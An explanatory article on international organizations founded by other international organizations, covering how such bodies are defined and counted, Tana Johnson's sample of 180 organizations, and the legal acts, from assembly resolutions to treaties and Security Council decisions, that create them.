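# International organizations created by other international organizations

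## What it means for one organization to create another

An intergovernmental organization is a lasting body whose members are governments, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Bank or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). There are hundreds of others, some dealing with matters as narrow as tuna fishing or the bamboo trade. Governments founded many of these bodies at treaty conferences, but Tana Johnson (2014), in *The Making of Global Governance*, found that the staff of existing organizations helped design most of those founded since the 1950s. In such cases the existing organization is called the parent and the new one its offspring. However, different people propose, draft, approve and house a new organization, so whether one organization "created" another depends on which of these steps is meant.

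### The parts of an intergovernmental organization

Lawyers have never agreed on a definition of an international organization. Jan Klabbers, in *An Introduction to International Organizations Law*, thinks a complete one is impossible because founders follow no blueprint and give the new body whatever organs and powers seem useful for its purpose. He instead lists usual features, each with exceptions. States normally create the organization, and two are enough. The International Court of Justice accepted that the commission through which Argentina and Uruguay manage their shared river is an international organization. Yet the European Union, which is not a state, was a founding member of the World Trade Organization. The founding act is normally a treaty, a written agreement between states under international law, but Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, name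 the Nordic Council and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum among the bodies that began without one.

Most of these organizations consist of member governments, a governing body and a secretariat. The governments pay for the organization and send delegates to the governing body, which sets policy and approves the budget. Large organizations usually have two governing bodies, an assembly of every member and a smaller council or board. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who work for the organization and not for their home governments. Between meetings they write the papers, run the programmes and keep the accounts. Secretariats vary widely in size. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) reports nine full-time workers at a North Atlantic fisheries body, while Johnson puts the UN Secretariat at more than 40,000.

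Legal standing matters as well. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) compare the privileges, immunities and legal capacities of full international organizations and looser networks, along with their members and staff. Immunity protects an organization from lawsuits in national courts. Legal personality lets it sign contracts, employ staff, own property and make agreements in its own name. A new body without legal personality needs another organization to do these things on its behalf.

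### Bretton Woods and the commission for Latin America

The familiar picture of how an international organization is founded comes from July 1944, when delegates of 44 countries, 730 people by the World Bank's count, met for three weeks at a hotel in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. On the last day they signed the agreement for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which would watch over exchange rates and lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which would finance reconstruction and development. National officials had drafted the texts. The final versions owed most to plans that the United States had prepared beforehand, with British contributions, although other governments had brought their own proposals to earlier consultations. Federal Reserve History's *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* says the IMF formally came into existence only in December 1945, when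 its first 29 members signed its Articles of Agreement.

Legal scholarship on international organizations developed around a model in which member states set up an organization, give it tasks and receive the benefits, with no one else involved. *Vacuum assumption in international organizations law* traces this model to the river commissions of the early nineteenth century.

The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America (CEPAL, in its Spanish acronym), by contrast, began with a proposal that a delegate made without his government's authority. On 14 July 1947 Hernán Santa Cruz, Chile's delegate to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to put the proposal before the Economic and Social Council, which then had 18 member governments. His government's cable of support arrived only days later, Santa Cruz recalled in a memoir that opens a collection of founding documents from CEPAL (1988). The industrial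 powers were unenthusiastic. Canada thought it a mistake to divide the UN's economic work by region. Britain and Canada argued that the existing commissions for Europe and Asia were temporary and served only to repair war damage. The United States wanted to wait for a Pan-American conference, since the Americas already had an economic council, and the Soviet Union saw no reason for the Council to deal with countries the war had not directly touched.

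So that summer the Council appointed a committee to study the idea instead of establishing the commission. Pierre Mendès France, the French delegate, promised Santa Cruz the European votes if France, Britain and the Netherlands, which had territories in the region, could have seats on the committee. Three senior officials of the UN Secretariat, David Owen, David Weintraub and Harold Caustin, wrote a study of economic conditions in Latin America, and the Secretary-General supplied cost estimates. Four Latin American delegates submitted a second study. The committee's chairman reported in favour of the commission on 9 February 1948, according to the minutes of the Council's *One Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1948), and the Council then established it by resolution. ECLAC, as the commission now calls itself, dates the resolution to 25 February; the United Nations' library guide *Economic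 Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC)* gives 5 March. The first session opened in June. Governments had already ratified the UN Charter, so nothing further had to go to national parliaments.

Johnson counts this commission among the organizations that existing staff helped to establish. Santa Cruz's account supports this but suggests that the help could be modest. In his account, a delegate had the idea and delegates bargained over it, while the staff contributed a study and a budget. Santa Cruz was writing forty years later about one of the proudest episodes of his career, and may have overstated the delegates' role. Still, the minutes of the Council's *Hundred and Third Meeting* (1947) confirm that Chile formally moved the proposal.

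### Deciding, drafting and hosting

Bretton Woods and the Latin American commission differ in several ways at once, which makes it easy to treat three separate questions as one:

- Who took the decision? It may have been governments at a conference of their own, or the council or assembly of an organization that already existed.
- Who drafted the design? It may have been national officials or existing international staff.
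- Where did the new body end up? It may have its own offices and its own legal personality, or it may depend on a host, an organization that supplies offices, staff contracts, accounts or legal cover, whether or not it had anything to do with the founding.

Who votes for an organization, who designs it and what it belongs to can vary separately. The UN Development Programme, which runs aid projects in poor countries, resembles the Latin American commission in that governments sitting in UN bodies voted for it and it belongs to the UN, but its design came largely from the staff. By Johnson's account, the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council built it on proposals from the UN Secretariat, after officials had spent years encouraging poor countries to demand something of the kind. One of those officials was David Owen, who had also helped with the Latin American study. In other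 cases, governments and staff worked out the design together. American officials bargained over the design of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with staff of the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, and OECD staff helped to negotiate the International Energy Agency at the governments' invitation.

Hosting varies just as much. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, was negotiated in the late 1980s. Johnson found that the staff of Interpol, the IMF and other relevant organizations had essentially no role in those negotiations. A small group of wealthy democracies designed the task force for themselves, so it belongs with the IMF on deciding and drafting. Yet its secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters in Paris, so its address alone would suggest that the OECD created it.

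Occasionally no government takes the founding decision. In 1994 the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD, the Bank for International Settlements and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development founded the Joint Vienna Institute to help eastern European countries move to market economies. Klabbers cites it as an organization that other organizations created entirely by themselves.

Such cases are rare because the councils that vote to create new bodies consist of governments. If the creator is whoever makes the decision, then governments create nearly all international organizations. In Johnson's random sample of 180 organizations, states had some part in every founding, if only to approve what staff had already prepared. But international staff took part in the drafting for about two-thirds of the organizations that exist today.

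Accounts of the founding of UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS, likewise differ. Johnson stresses that the staff of six UN agencies designed it and that states did little more than approve the result. Busby (2015), in *Are states losing control to IOs?*, a largely admiring review of Johnson's book, points out that many of the agencies disliked having a joint programme forced on them. The two accounts are compatible because the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, tired of dealing with several competing AIDS programmes, demanded a single one but lacked the knowledge to design it and left that to the agencies.

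### From department to separate organization

A new body can have varying degrees of independence from the organization that creates it. The least independent kind is an internal department or programme, which has no member governments of its own and whose staff report to the head of the parent organization. One example was the World Health Organization's Global Programme on AIDS, which predated UNAIDS.

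A subsidiary organ is more separate from its parent. The parent's council or assembly creates it by a decision, without a new treaty, and usually gives it a governing body made up of governments. The Latin American commission has member governments, regular sessions and a headquarters in Santiago, but it remains part of the UN. A hosted body can be more independent. It may have its own members, board and rules, while another organization employs its staff and keeps its accounts. The most separate organizations have their own founding treaty, budget and legal personality, as the IMF does. Even a legally separate organization may have little independence in its daily work. The International Development Association, which lends to the poorest countries, has its own treaty but shares its staff and governing body with the World Bank's original lending arm.

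The boundaries between these steps are not sharp. Klabbers concedes that nobody can say exactly where a "treaty organ", such as the European Court of Human Rights, ends and an organization begins. The regular conferences of the parties to environmental treaties meet every formal requirement for an organization, yet many lawyers do not think of them as organizations. The Union of International Associations' *Yearbook of International Organizations Online User Guide* has one category for internal units and another for offshoots that function on their own, and the editors move a unit to the second when they judge its activities independent enough. Johnson's sample leaves out merely internal bodies, such as the education committee of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but keeps the UN's Latin American commission, which another researcher could reasonably have excluded too.

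Some bodies fall outside this range. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which UN officials helped bring about in 2002, has an independent secretariat and a board that includes governments, charities and companies. Its founders set it up as a foundation under Swiss law, without a treaty.

### Offspring, emanations and linked organizations

Scholars have several names for organizations that come out of other organizations, and the names cover different sets of bodies. "Emanation" entered political science through Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan (1996), *Inertia and change in the constellation of international governmental organizations, 1981–1992*, a census which found that most of the organizations created in those years came from other organizations, not governments. Vabulas and Snidal cite the census for emanations as organizations "whose creators are IGOs, not states"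 (IGO stands for intergovernmental organization), a definition based on who decided to create the organization. Johnson cites it for organizations that staff of existing organizations helped create, a definition based on who did the drafting. The Union of International Associations uses the word far more loosely, for offshoots of places and persons as well as organizations, and for almost any body with another organization's name in its title.

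To avoid this confusion, Johnson uses the term "IGO progeny" for organizations that the staff of an existing organization helped to design, even in a small way. Johnson's scale of involvement runs from supplying information, through sponsoring conferences and drafting proposals, to acting as the main creators. Busby calls these organizations "offspring".

"Linked organization" is a newer term for a body that member states create and formally affiliate with an organization they already belong to. The governments count as its creators. This category overlaps with offspring, but some organizations fit only one of the two. If UN officials help write the treaty for an organization that afterwards has no tie to the UN, that organization is offspring but not a linked organization. If governments draft a new fund's charter without help from international staff and attach the fund to a development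 bank they already own, it is a linked organization but does not meet Johnson's test.

How the UN Environment Programme is classified depends on the question being asked. Vabulas and Snidal list it as an emanation, meaning a body created by an organization rather than by states, because the UN General Assembly established it in 1972. The governments that voted for it in the Assembly could equally call it their own creation, as the idea of a linked organization implies. The Correlates of War dataset, the most widely used list of international organizations, omits it because, as Roger and Rowan explain, the dataset includes only bodies that states created by treaty.

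## How many organizations were created this way

The UN Environment Programme is one of hundreds of bodies that appear on some lists of international organizations and not on others. Researchers who include such bodies report totals at least twice as large as those who leave them out, so the percentage created by other organizations depends on the list used. Most of the evidence comes from the Union of International Associations' *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a directory that gives a few lines on how each organization began. Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan tried to count every organization, while Tana Johnson examined a random sample more closely.

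### The census of 1981 and 1992

Shanks and colleagues found that a third of the organizations that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992. A slightly larger number of new ones, most of them emanations, had appeared in the meantime.

*International Organizations* (Alvarez 2006), an essay for the centenary of the *American Journal of International Law*, gives totals by type from a 2001 article by the lawyer Eric Stein. Between 1982 and 1992, the number of organizations that governments had created by treaty fell from 394 to 339, while emanations rose from 669 to 808, or from 63 to 70 percent of the total. These numbers almost certainly come originally from the census. They imply a net gain of 84 organizations, which fits a "slightly larger number" of births than deaths, and the 1981 Yearbook came out in 1982, which would explain the difference of a year.

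If so, they allow a rough estimate of how many of the new organizations were emanations. The earlier list had 1,063 organizations. If a third disappeared, about 709 survived, and about 438 of the 1,147 on the later list must have been new. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) reports from the same census that emanations died at a significantly higher rate than organizations that governments founded directly. So more than a third of the 669 emanations disappeared and fewer than 446 survived, and over 360 of the 808 emanations in 1992 were new. By this estimate, emanations made up more than four-fifths of the new organizations. The estimate assumes that no organization changed category, although the Yearbook's editors sometimes reclassify them.

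The period was unusual because most organizations of the Eastern bloc vanished or became inactive, as did many regional organizations of developing countries. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who traced organizations back to 1815, found that closures cluster around geopolitical upheavals, so the loss of a third in eleven years is probably not a normal rate. The end of the Cold War may also explain part of the fall in treaty-based organizations. Even so, the number of treaty-based organizations fell by 14 percent while the total including emanations grew by 8 percent, so counting only the treaty-based ones would have suggested that international cooperation was shrinking.

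### Johnson's random sample

The census divides organizations by who created them. Johnson studied who had taken part in their design, which takes more research for each organization. For *The Making of Global Governance*, Johnson drew 180 organizations at random from the 2008 Yearbook and checked each entry against other sources, such as the organization's own website, the Register of United Nations Bodies and the United Nations Treaty Series. The organizations in the sample date from 1902 to 2006. Three-quarters deal with economic or social matters, 13 percent deal with what Johnson calls high politics, such as defence, energy or governance, and the rest are for general cooperation.

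Johnson could date 175 of the 180 organizations. Existing international staff had no part in designing any of those founded before 1945. They took part in about 40 percent of those founded between 1945 and 1949, and in between 55 and 80 percent of those founded in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. It is not surprising that governments worked alone in the early years, since few secretariats existed that could have helped. Johnson puts the total number of intergovernmental organizations in the 1940s at a few dozen.

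Johnson's figures for single decades are imprecise because the organizations are divided among eight periods, with an average of about 22 in each. At that size, a share near 60 percent has a sampling error of about 20 percentage points either way. The difference between a decade at 55 percent and a decade at 80 percent could therefore be largely chance, and the sample is too small to show whether staff involvement has risen or fallen since the 1950s.

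The estimate of the overall share is much more precise. Johnson reports it as 65 percent. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or about 3.6 points here. Ninety-five percent of samples this size would give a share within about 7 points of the true one, so the true share among the organizations listed in 2008 was probably between 58 and 72 percent.

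Because staff involvement can be slight or decisive, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, sort the same 180 organizations into three groups: those that governments designed alone, those that governments negotiated while staff of existing organizations only provided support services, and those that such staff helped design.

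| Who designed the organization | Number | Share | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments alone | 65 | 36% | 29–43% |
| Governments, with existing staff in support | 81 | 45% | 38–52% |
| Existing staff, with substantial input | 34 | 19% | 13–25% |
| Any staff involvement | 115 | 64% | 57–71% |

(The 115 organizations with some staff involvement are strictly 64 percent of the sample, a point below the published figure, so the range in the table is a point lower too.)

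Johnson and Urpelainen quote two Yearbook entries that show how the coding works. According to the IMF's entry, government representatives negotiated its articles at Bretton Woods, so it counts as the work of governments alone. The entry for the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, an early scientific body on climate change, lists the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the International Council for Science as its founders in 1985, so it counts as having substantial staff input. Where the sources indicated staff involvement but not its extent, the researchers assumed that staff had only given support. The count of 34 organizations with substantial input is therefore a minimum, and some of the 81 above them in the table probably belong with them.

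### Staff involvement and founding treaties

These results support the claim that staff of existing organizations took part in creating most of today's organizations, because even the bottom of the likely range is above half, but not the stronger claim that they designed most of them. Staff demonstrably shaped the design in about a fifth of cases. That share could be considerably higher because of how the researchers treated unclear cases, but a majority would require 57 more organizations, or 70 percent of the support group.

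Johnson's data also don't show that most organizations began without a treaty, because Johnson recorded who took part in the founding, not the legal form it took. All 81 organizations in the support group came out of negotiations between governments, which often end in a treaty. Staff can also draft a treaty. The Caribbean Environment Program, which is in the sample, began as a plan by officials of the UN Environment Programme, and in 1983 the United States and twelve other countries signed a formal convention for it. Governments can also create an organization without either staff or a treaty. The Group of Eight, also in the sample, began when the leaders of large industrial countries started to meet.

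The census gives more direct evidence about treaties because it divides organizations into treaty-based ones and emanations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, citing the census, notes that states generally join an emanation by being members of its parent, without a separate treaty procedure. This suggests that most organizations on a broad list in 1992 had no treaty of their own. There are exceptions, such as the International Development Association, which has its own treaty.

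The census's 63 to 70 percent and Johnson's 65 percent agree less than they seem to, because the census measures who created an organization and Johnson measures who helped to design it. Johnson cites the census in support, but both rely on the Yearbook, so an error in its coverage would affect both figures.

### Weaknesses of the sample

Johnson sampled only organizations that still existed in 2008, and many others had closed by then. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 561 organizations that governments founded by direct agreement between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. If organizations that staff helped to found close more often than others, as emanations did in the 1980s, then a sample of survivors understates how often staff took part. For example, if staff helped to found 70 of every 100 organizations in some decade, and half of those lasted until 2008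 compared with 70 percent of the other 30, the survivors would number 35 and 21. The sample would then show staff involvement in 63 percent of foundings instead of 70 percent.

The sample was drawn in 2008, so it excludes organizations that had closed by then. Older organizations are more likely to be missing because they have had longer to close. This could explain some of the rise from 40 percent in the late 1940s to a majority in later decades. It also weakens the finding that governments worked entirely alone before 1945. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the world wars, had a permanent secretariat. If its officials helped to found organizations that later closed, the sample would miss them.

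The coding relies on brief descriptions of each organization. Johnson coded every organization twice, in a different random order each time. Fewer than 10 percent of the codes changed, mostly because new information had appeared on an organization's website. A second person checked some of the organizations and found no major problems. The coding was therefore consistent, but it could still miss facts that the descriptions left out. A description may name the UN General Assembly as founder when governments wrote the whole design and used the Assembly only to approve it, or name only governments when staff drafted the text. Johnson needed a long case study, with interviews, to establish what UN officials had contributed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

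The share of organizations with staff involvement would fall to exactly half if 25 of the 115 counted were really created by governments alone. If 18 were, a tenth of the whole sample, the share would still be 54 percent, although sampling error could then take it below half. Mistakes that missed staff involvement are at least as plausible, because staff work leaves fewer public traces than a signing ceremony.

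A harder problem is that Johnson left out "mere subsidiary or internal bodies", but many entries in the full list that Johnson and Urpelainen published look like just that. Besides the UN itself, the list includes the UN Security Council, a subregional office of the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the UNESCO regional office for education in the Arab states. It also includes Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (NATO's main military command), a Caribbean arts festival and a project for a motorway across Europe.

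Judging by their names, about thirty of the 180 organizations are offices, commands, committees, programmes or missions of a larger organization. If staff helped found all thirty, removing them would leave 150 organizations, 85 of which (57 percent) had staff involvement. The share is unlikely to fall that far, because governments designed some of these bodies too. The UN, the Security Council and the International Court of Justice are separate entries, although governments settled all three in a single negotiation in 1945. Repetition of this kind inflates the governments' share.

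Removing forums, at the other end of the sample, raises the figure. Johnson and Urpelainen class 39 of the 180 bodies as forums, such as regular meetings of ministers or members of parliament, which often have no permanent staff. Governments alone founded 25 of these. Without the forums, staff of existing organizations took part in founding 101 of 141 organizations, or 72 percent. The share stays above half under quite different definitions of an organization, but a researcher could move it by 15 points by choosing which doubtful cases to drop.

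Finally, each organization counts once, whatever its size, so the World Bank has the same weight as the International Tropical Fruits Network. Weighting by staff or budget would give more importance to the World Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization, which governments designed without help from international staff, but also to the UN Development Programme and the World Food Programme, which owe much of their design to such staff. It is hard to guess whether the 65 percent would rise or fall. The figure measures how often international staff take part in founding an organization, not the share of international activity or money that passes through organizations they helped design.

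### The dispute over what to count

The disagreement over small and dependent bodies goes back to the first systematic lists. The political scientists Michael Wallace and David Singer published a count for 1816 to 1964. According to the Union of International Associations' *Types of International Organization*, they included organizations with private members alongside governments if governments had created them by a formal agreement. By that test, the Joint Vienna Institute would not count as an intergovernmental organization, because five existing organizations founded it.

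Wallace and Singer also left out emanations because they did not consider them independent of the organizations that created them. Correlates of War, the project that continued their list, also excluded them. The project's *IGO codebook v2.1* gives a total of 495 organizations between 1816 and 2000. The project planned to add emanations in a later version, but thought the omission made little difference to the older data because emanations were "almost exclusively a post-1965 phenomenon".

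Johnson's sample makes that doubtful, since existing staff helped create about 40 percent of the late-1940s organizations and most of those from the 1950s. The two statements might both be true if staff in the early years mostly helped governments create organizations that then became independent. But the UN's commission for Latin America and the Asia-Pacific Fishery Commission, which the Food and Agriculture Organization's staff helped establish, both came out of existing organizations in 1948. A dataset without such organizations leaves out part of the early history as well as most of the later growth.

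Eilstrup-Sangiovanni has reasonable grounds for using the narrow rule to study how organizations end. An organization created by a vote of its parent's council may close for different reasons from one created by treaty, and mixing the two could hide why each kind closes. The definition requires at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. This excludes, for instance, the river commission of Argentina and Uruguay and temporary courts such as the tribunal for Rwanda, which is in Johnson's sample. The narrow rule would, however, remove most of the relevant cases from a study of how organizations are created.

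The Yearbook's publisher takes the opposite approach and lists almost everything, sorted by type. The Union of International Associations' *Links from intergovernmental organizations (IGOs) by paragraph* (2005) gives the position in 2004:

- 973 bodies in the group it calls international organizations
- 1,440 dependent bodies, a group that includes emanations and internal units
- 2,473 "organizational substitutes", which are mainly treaties and series of conferences that do some of the work of an organization without being one
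- 108 national bodies with an international role
- 2,356 bodies that were inactive, unconfirmed or otherwise excluded

In 2004 there were 973 intergovernmental organizations, or 2,413 counting dependent ones, or 4,886 counting substitutes as well. The 1,440 dependent organizations made up 60 percent of the middle total and 29 percent of the largest. Neither percentage is comparable with the census's 70 percent for 1992, because the 1,440 include purely internal units and the 973 include some organizations of unusual form. The table mainly shows that whether most international organizations came from other ones depends on which list is used.

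Newer counts measure other things. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) uses the Correlates of War data to study what happens after an organization closes, and reports that 200 of the 534 organizations created since 1815 have ended. For the dependent bodies that Correlates of War leaves out, the most useful recent figure is the 1,200 linked organizations in a 2024 dataset of foundings from 1945 to 2012.

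The 1,200 linked organizations outnumber the 534 conventional ones in Correlates of War by more than two to one. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and a few organizations, including the International Development Association, are on both lists. About 980 of the 1,200 have a direct tie to a parent organization that is also in Correlates of War. Some of the others belong to parents outside that dataset, and some began as separate organizations and became linked only later, so they were not created this way.

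The count of 1,200 linked organizations cannot replace Johnson's 65 percent, because staff may have had no part in designing a linked organization. The count also doesn't show how many organizations lack a treaty, because governments set up some linked organizations through a separate treaty, which each country had to sign, and others by a vote in the parent's assembly.

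## The legal acts that create a new body

Governments can create a body inside or beside an existing organization in four main ways. The organization's assembly or council can pass a resolution, willing members can sign a separate agreement within the organization, two organizations can set up a joint body, or the organization can convene a conference that writes a treaty. The methods that need the least agreement generally give the new body the least power over governments. The main exception is the UN Security Council, which can give a new body power over governments by passing a resolution.

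| Legal act | Who votes | Majority | National ratification | Powers that can result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the parent | Members of its assembly or council | Usually a simple majority | No | Research, programmes, advice, decisions that bind the parent itself |
| Council decision plus an agreement among willing members | The whole council, then the willing members | Depends on the parent, from two-thirds to consensus | Only if the agreement is a treaty that requires it | Duties for the members that take part |
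| Agreement between parents | The governing body of each parent | Each parent's own rule | No | Mostly standards and advice |
| Treaty from a conference that the parent convenes | Delegates of the states attending | Two-thirds, unless they choose another rule | Yes, by each state that joins | Whatever the members accept, including inspections |

### A vote in the parent's assembly or council

Article 7 of the United Nations Charter provides for subsidiary organs in general terms. Article 22 gives the General Assembly the power to create them, Article 29 gives it to the Security Council, and Article 68 gives it to the Economic and Social Council, which used it to create the Economic Commission for Latin America.

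In the Assembly, a simple majority of the governments present and voting is normally enough. Article 18 requires two-thirds for "important questions", which include the budget, so a narrow majority could create an organ and then fail to get money for it. In the Economic and Social Council a simple majority is always enough, which in 1948 was ten votes at most. No parliament has to ratify the decision, and governments in the minority cannot block it. The Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006 by 170 votes to 4, with the United States among the four. The United Nations' *Subsidiary organs of the General Assembly* lists the council together with the governing body of the UN Environment Programme.

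The Security Council has 15 members, and a decision needs nine votes. The five permanent members can veto decisions of substance but not procedural ones, and Article 29 is in the Charter's section on procedure. In 1959 the Soviet Union voted against sending a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos, but the Council sent it because its president treated the vote as procedural. The Soviet delegate objected that an investigation was a matter of substance. Most governments would probably say the same of creating an organ with powers to coerce, so in practice all five permanent members must consent to such an organ or at least abstain. The United Nations' *Subsidiary Organs* describes a wide variety of bodies created under Article 29, some for peace and security and others for the Council's own working methods.

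A body created by resolution can do research, run programmes and spend what the parent or donors give it. It can rarely give governments orders, since the Assembly itself can mostly only make recommendations to them. The new body can still have considerable freedom in its daily work. The United Nations' *Article 22*, a study of the Assembly's practice in the 2000s, leaves out the UN University and the UN Capital Development Fund, both created by Assembly resolution, because they are mainly autonomous.

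### An agreement among the willing members

A resolution gives every member of the parent a new body, including those that don't want one. If only some members are interested, the council can approve a body that those members run under their own agreement, as the OECD did with the International Energy Agency in 1974. OECD decisions require the agreement of all members, but a member that abstains does not block the decision and is not bound by it.

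The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, uses this method routinely and calls the result a "partial agreement". Under rules from 1993, its Committee of Ministers must first authorize the activity by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. The governments that want to take part then agree on the statute and pay for the work. Eighteen governments had already founded the Venice Commission, which advises countries on constitutional law, by a partial agreement in 1990.

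Parliaments become involved depending on what the participants promise each other. The founders of the Venice Commission adopted a statute for an advisory body, which did not need ratification. The International Energy Agency's members promised to share oil in an emergency, so they signed a treaty. States can apply a treaty provisionally during national ratification, and the agency started work on that basis. The resulting duties apply only to the countries that accepted them, and the parent organization's other members have no vote over them.

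### A joint body of two parents

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, belongs to both the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). The FAO's conference of member governments voted to create it in November 1961. The WHO's assembly approved its statutes in May 1963, and the commission first met in Rome that summer. Each organization followed its own voting rules, and both required only a simple majority for this kind of decision. A country that belongs to either organization joins the commission by notifying either director-general, without ratification.

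When two organizations create a new body, either can delay its founding, as the eighteen months between the votes show, and neither can rewrite its statutes alone. But the new body can draw on the expertise and members of both. The FAO and the UN General Assembly created the World Food Programme through parallel resolutions in 1961, and the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in a similar way. The five founders of the Joint Vienna Institute instead signed a formal agreement, which made the institute an organization in its own right.

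Two organizations that create a joint body cannot give it authority over states that neither of them has. The standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, are voluntary. They gained force in 1995 through a treaty that governments had ratified for a different organization, the new World Trade Organization. Its agreement on food safety treats national rules that conform to Codex standards as compatible with trade law. That year the commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, over European objections. The United States and Canada then used the limits in their trade case against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef.

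### A treaty from a conference that the parent convenes

When a treaty creates the new body, the parent supplies the forum, the staff and often a draft. For instance, the General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to work on a convention on the rights of people with disabilities, and adopted the committee's text five years later. The *Article 22* study lists several such committees. The convention provides for a committee of experts that reviews how countries carry it out. The United Nations does not count treaty committees like this one as subsidiary organs of the Assembly, because a treaty creates them.

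At a treaty conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The vote does not bind any state to the treaty. Each government then signs and ratifies it under its own constitution, and the treaty enters into force once enough have done so. In 1998, the UN General Assembly convened a conference in Rome, where 120 states voted for the statute of the International Criminal Court, seven voted against and 21 abstained. The statute required 60 ratifications, and the court came into existence four years later.

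Despite the delay, a treaty can give a new body nearly any power its members accept. The International Criminal Court can try a president, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request an inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory. However, states can choose not to join. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court, and Egypt and North Korea have not joined the convention.

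### What a parent can give the body it creates

In the 1950s governments disputed whether a body created by resolution could have powers over its creator. The General Assembly had set up an Administrative Tribunal in 1949 to settle employment disputes between the UN and its staff. In 1953 the Secretary-General asked the Assembly for $179,420 to pay compensation that the tribunal had awarded in eleven dismissal cases. Most of the dismissals had resulted from American loyalty investigations, and the United States argued that the Assembly could refuse to pay. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion.

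In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the General Assembly could not refuse to give effect to the tribunal's awards. The Court reasoned that the Assembly had created a real court, unlike the board that advised the Secretary-General on staff appeals. Under its statute, the tribunal gave final judgments and could overturn the Secretary-General's decisions, and the Assembly could dismiss a member only if all the other members thought him unfit. A court's judgment binds the parties to the case, and one party was the UN as a whole, so the judgment bound the Assembly as part of the UN.

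The Charter has no article that mentions setting up courts. The judges relied on a 1949 opinion in which the Court had found that the UN has the powers it needs to do its work, as well as its written ones. *International Organizations* gives the power to conclude treaties as an example of these unwritten powers. The staff could not sue the UN in national courts because of its immunity, and the judges thought it hardly consistent with the Charter's aims to leave them with no remedy. They concluded that the UN had an implied power to create a tribunal and that the Assembly was the organ to use it.

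Some governments accepted this much but argued that an implied power could not override the Assembly's written power over the budget. The judges replied that the power to approve a budget does not include a right to refuse to pay debts the organization already owes. Others argued that a subordinate body can never bind its creator, but the judges pointed out that national parliaments often create courts whose rulings bind parliament. The Assembly had used its power to regulate staff matters and had not delegated a function of its own, since it has no judicial functions.

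The Assembly nevertheless kept control of the tribunal's future. According to the International Court of Justice, it could abolish the tribunal by repealing the statute, or provide for review of later judgments. It added a review procedure in 1955, and a two-level system of staff courts took over the tribunal's work in 2009. A parent organization can thus create a body with powers that the parent itself lacks, and can later abolish it, but must respect its decisions while it exists.

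The opinion concerned only the UN's relations with its own employees and required nothing of governments except that they go on paying their share. A case about peacekeeping brought the Court closer to the question of power over states. The General Assembly had sent a force to Egypt in 1956, and some governments later refused to contribute to the cost of peacekeeping. In 1962 the Court held by nine votes to five that such costs were expenses of the UN. It reasoned in part that the force had entered Egypt with Egypt's consent and was not there to coerce anyone.

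The parent's field of work also limits what it can create. In 1996 the Court declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer WHO's question on whether the use of nuclear weapons was lawful. It reasoned that an agency can work only in the field its founders gave it, and that WHO's concern was the weapons' effects on health, which are the same whether or not their use is legal. A health agency therefore probably could not create an arms control body, even if all its members voted for one.

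These rulings explain why a resolution alone cannot normally impose inspections on an unwilling state. Inspectors need a right to enter the country's territory, and the Assembly has no such right to pass on. The Assembly also cannot claim an implied power to inspect, because an implied power must serve a function that the members have already given the organization. A new body can offer inspections to countries that volunteer, but inspecting other countries requires a treaty they have joined or a Security Council decision.

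### The Security Council and the Yugoslavia tribunal

The Security Council can do more because UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. If it finds a threat to peace under Article 39, it can order measures short of force under Article 41. In February 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the Council decided to create an international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia and asked the Secretary-General how to set it up. In his report, the Secretary-General advised against a treaty because it would take too long to negotiate and the states that mattered most might not ratify it. The Council unanimously adopted the tribunal's statute on 25 May 1993. All states had a duty to cooperate, including those where the suspects lived.

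The first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. Article 41 mentions cutting economic relations, transport and diplomatic ties, but not courts. The tribunal's appeals judges rejected the argument in October 1995, reading the list as a set of examples because it begins with "these may include". They answered the objection that the Council has no judicial powers to delegate by noting that the Assembly had none either when it created the staff tribunal, and cited the 1954 opinion. Their reading of the text is persuasive, although they were deciding whether their own court was lawful.

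Arsanjani (2019), in a study for the Institute of International Law, groups the tribunals with other measures under Article 41, including a commission on compensation claims, transitional administrations and targeted sanctions. The Council can also impose inspections. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, it set up a special commission to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile sites as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq accepted the inspections but obstructed them for years, and the inspectors left in 1998.

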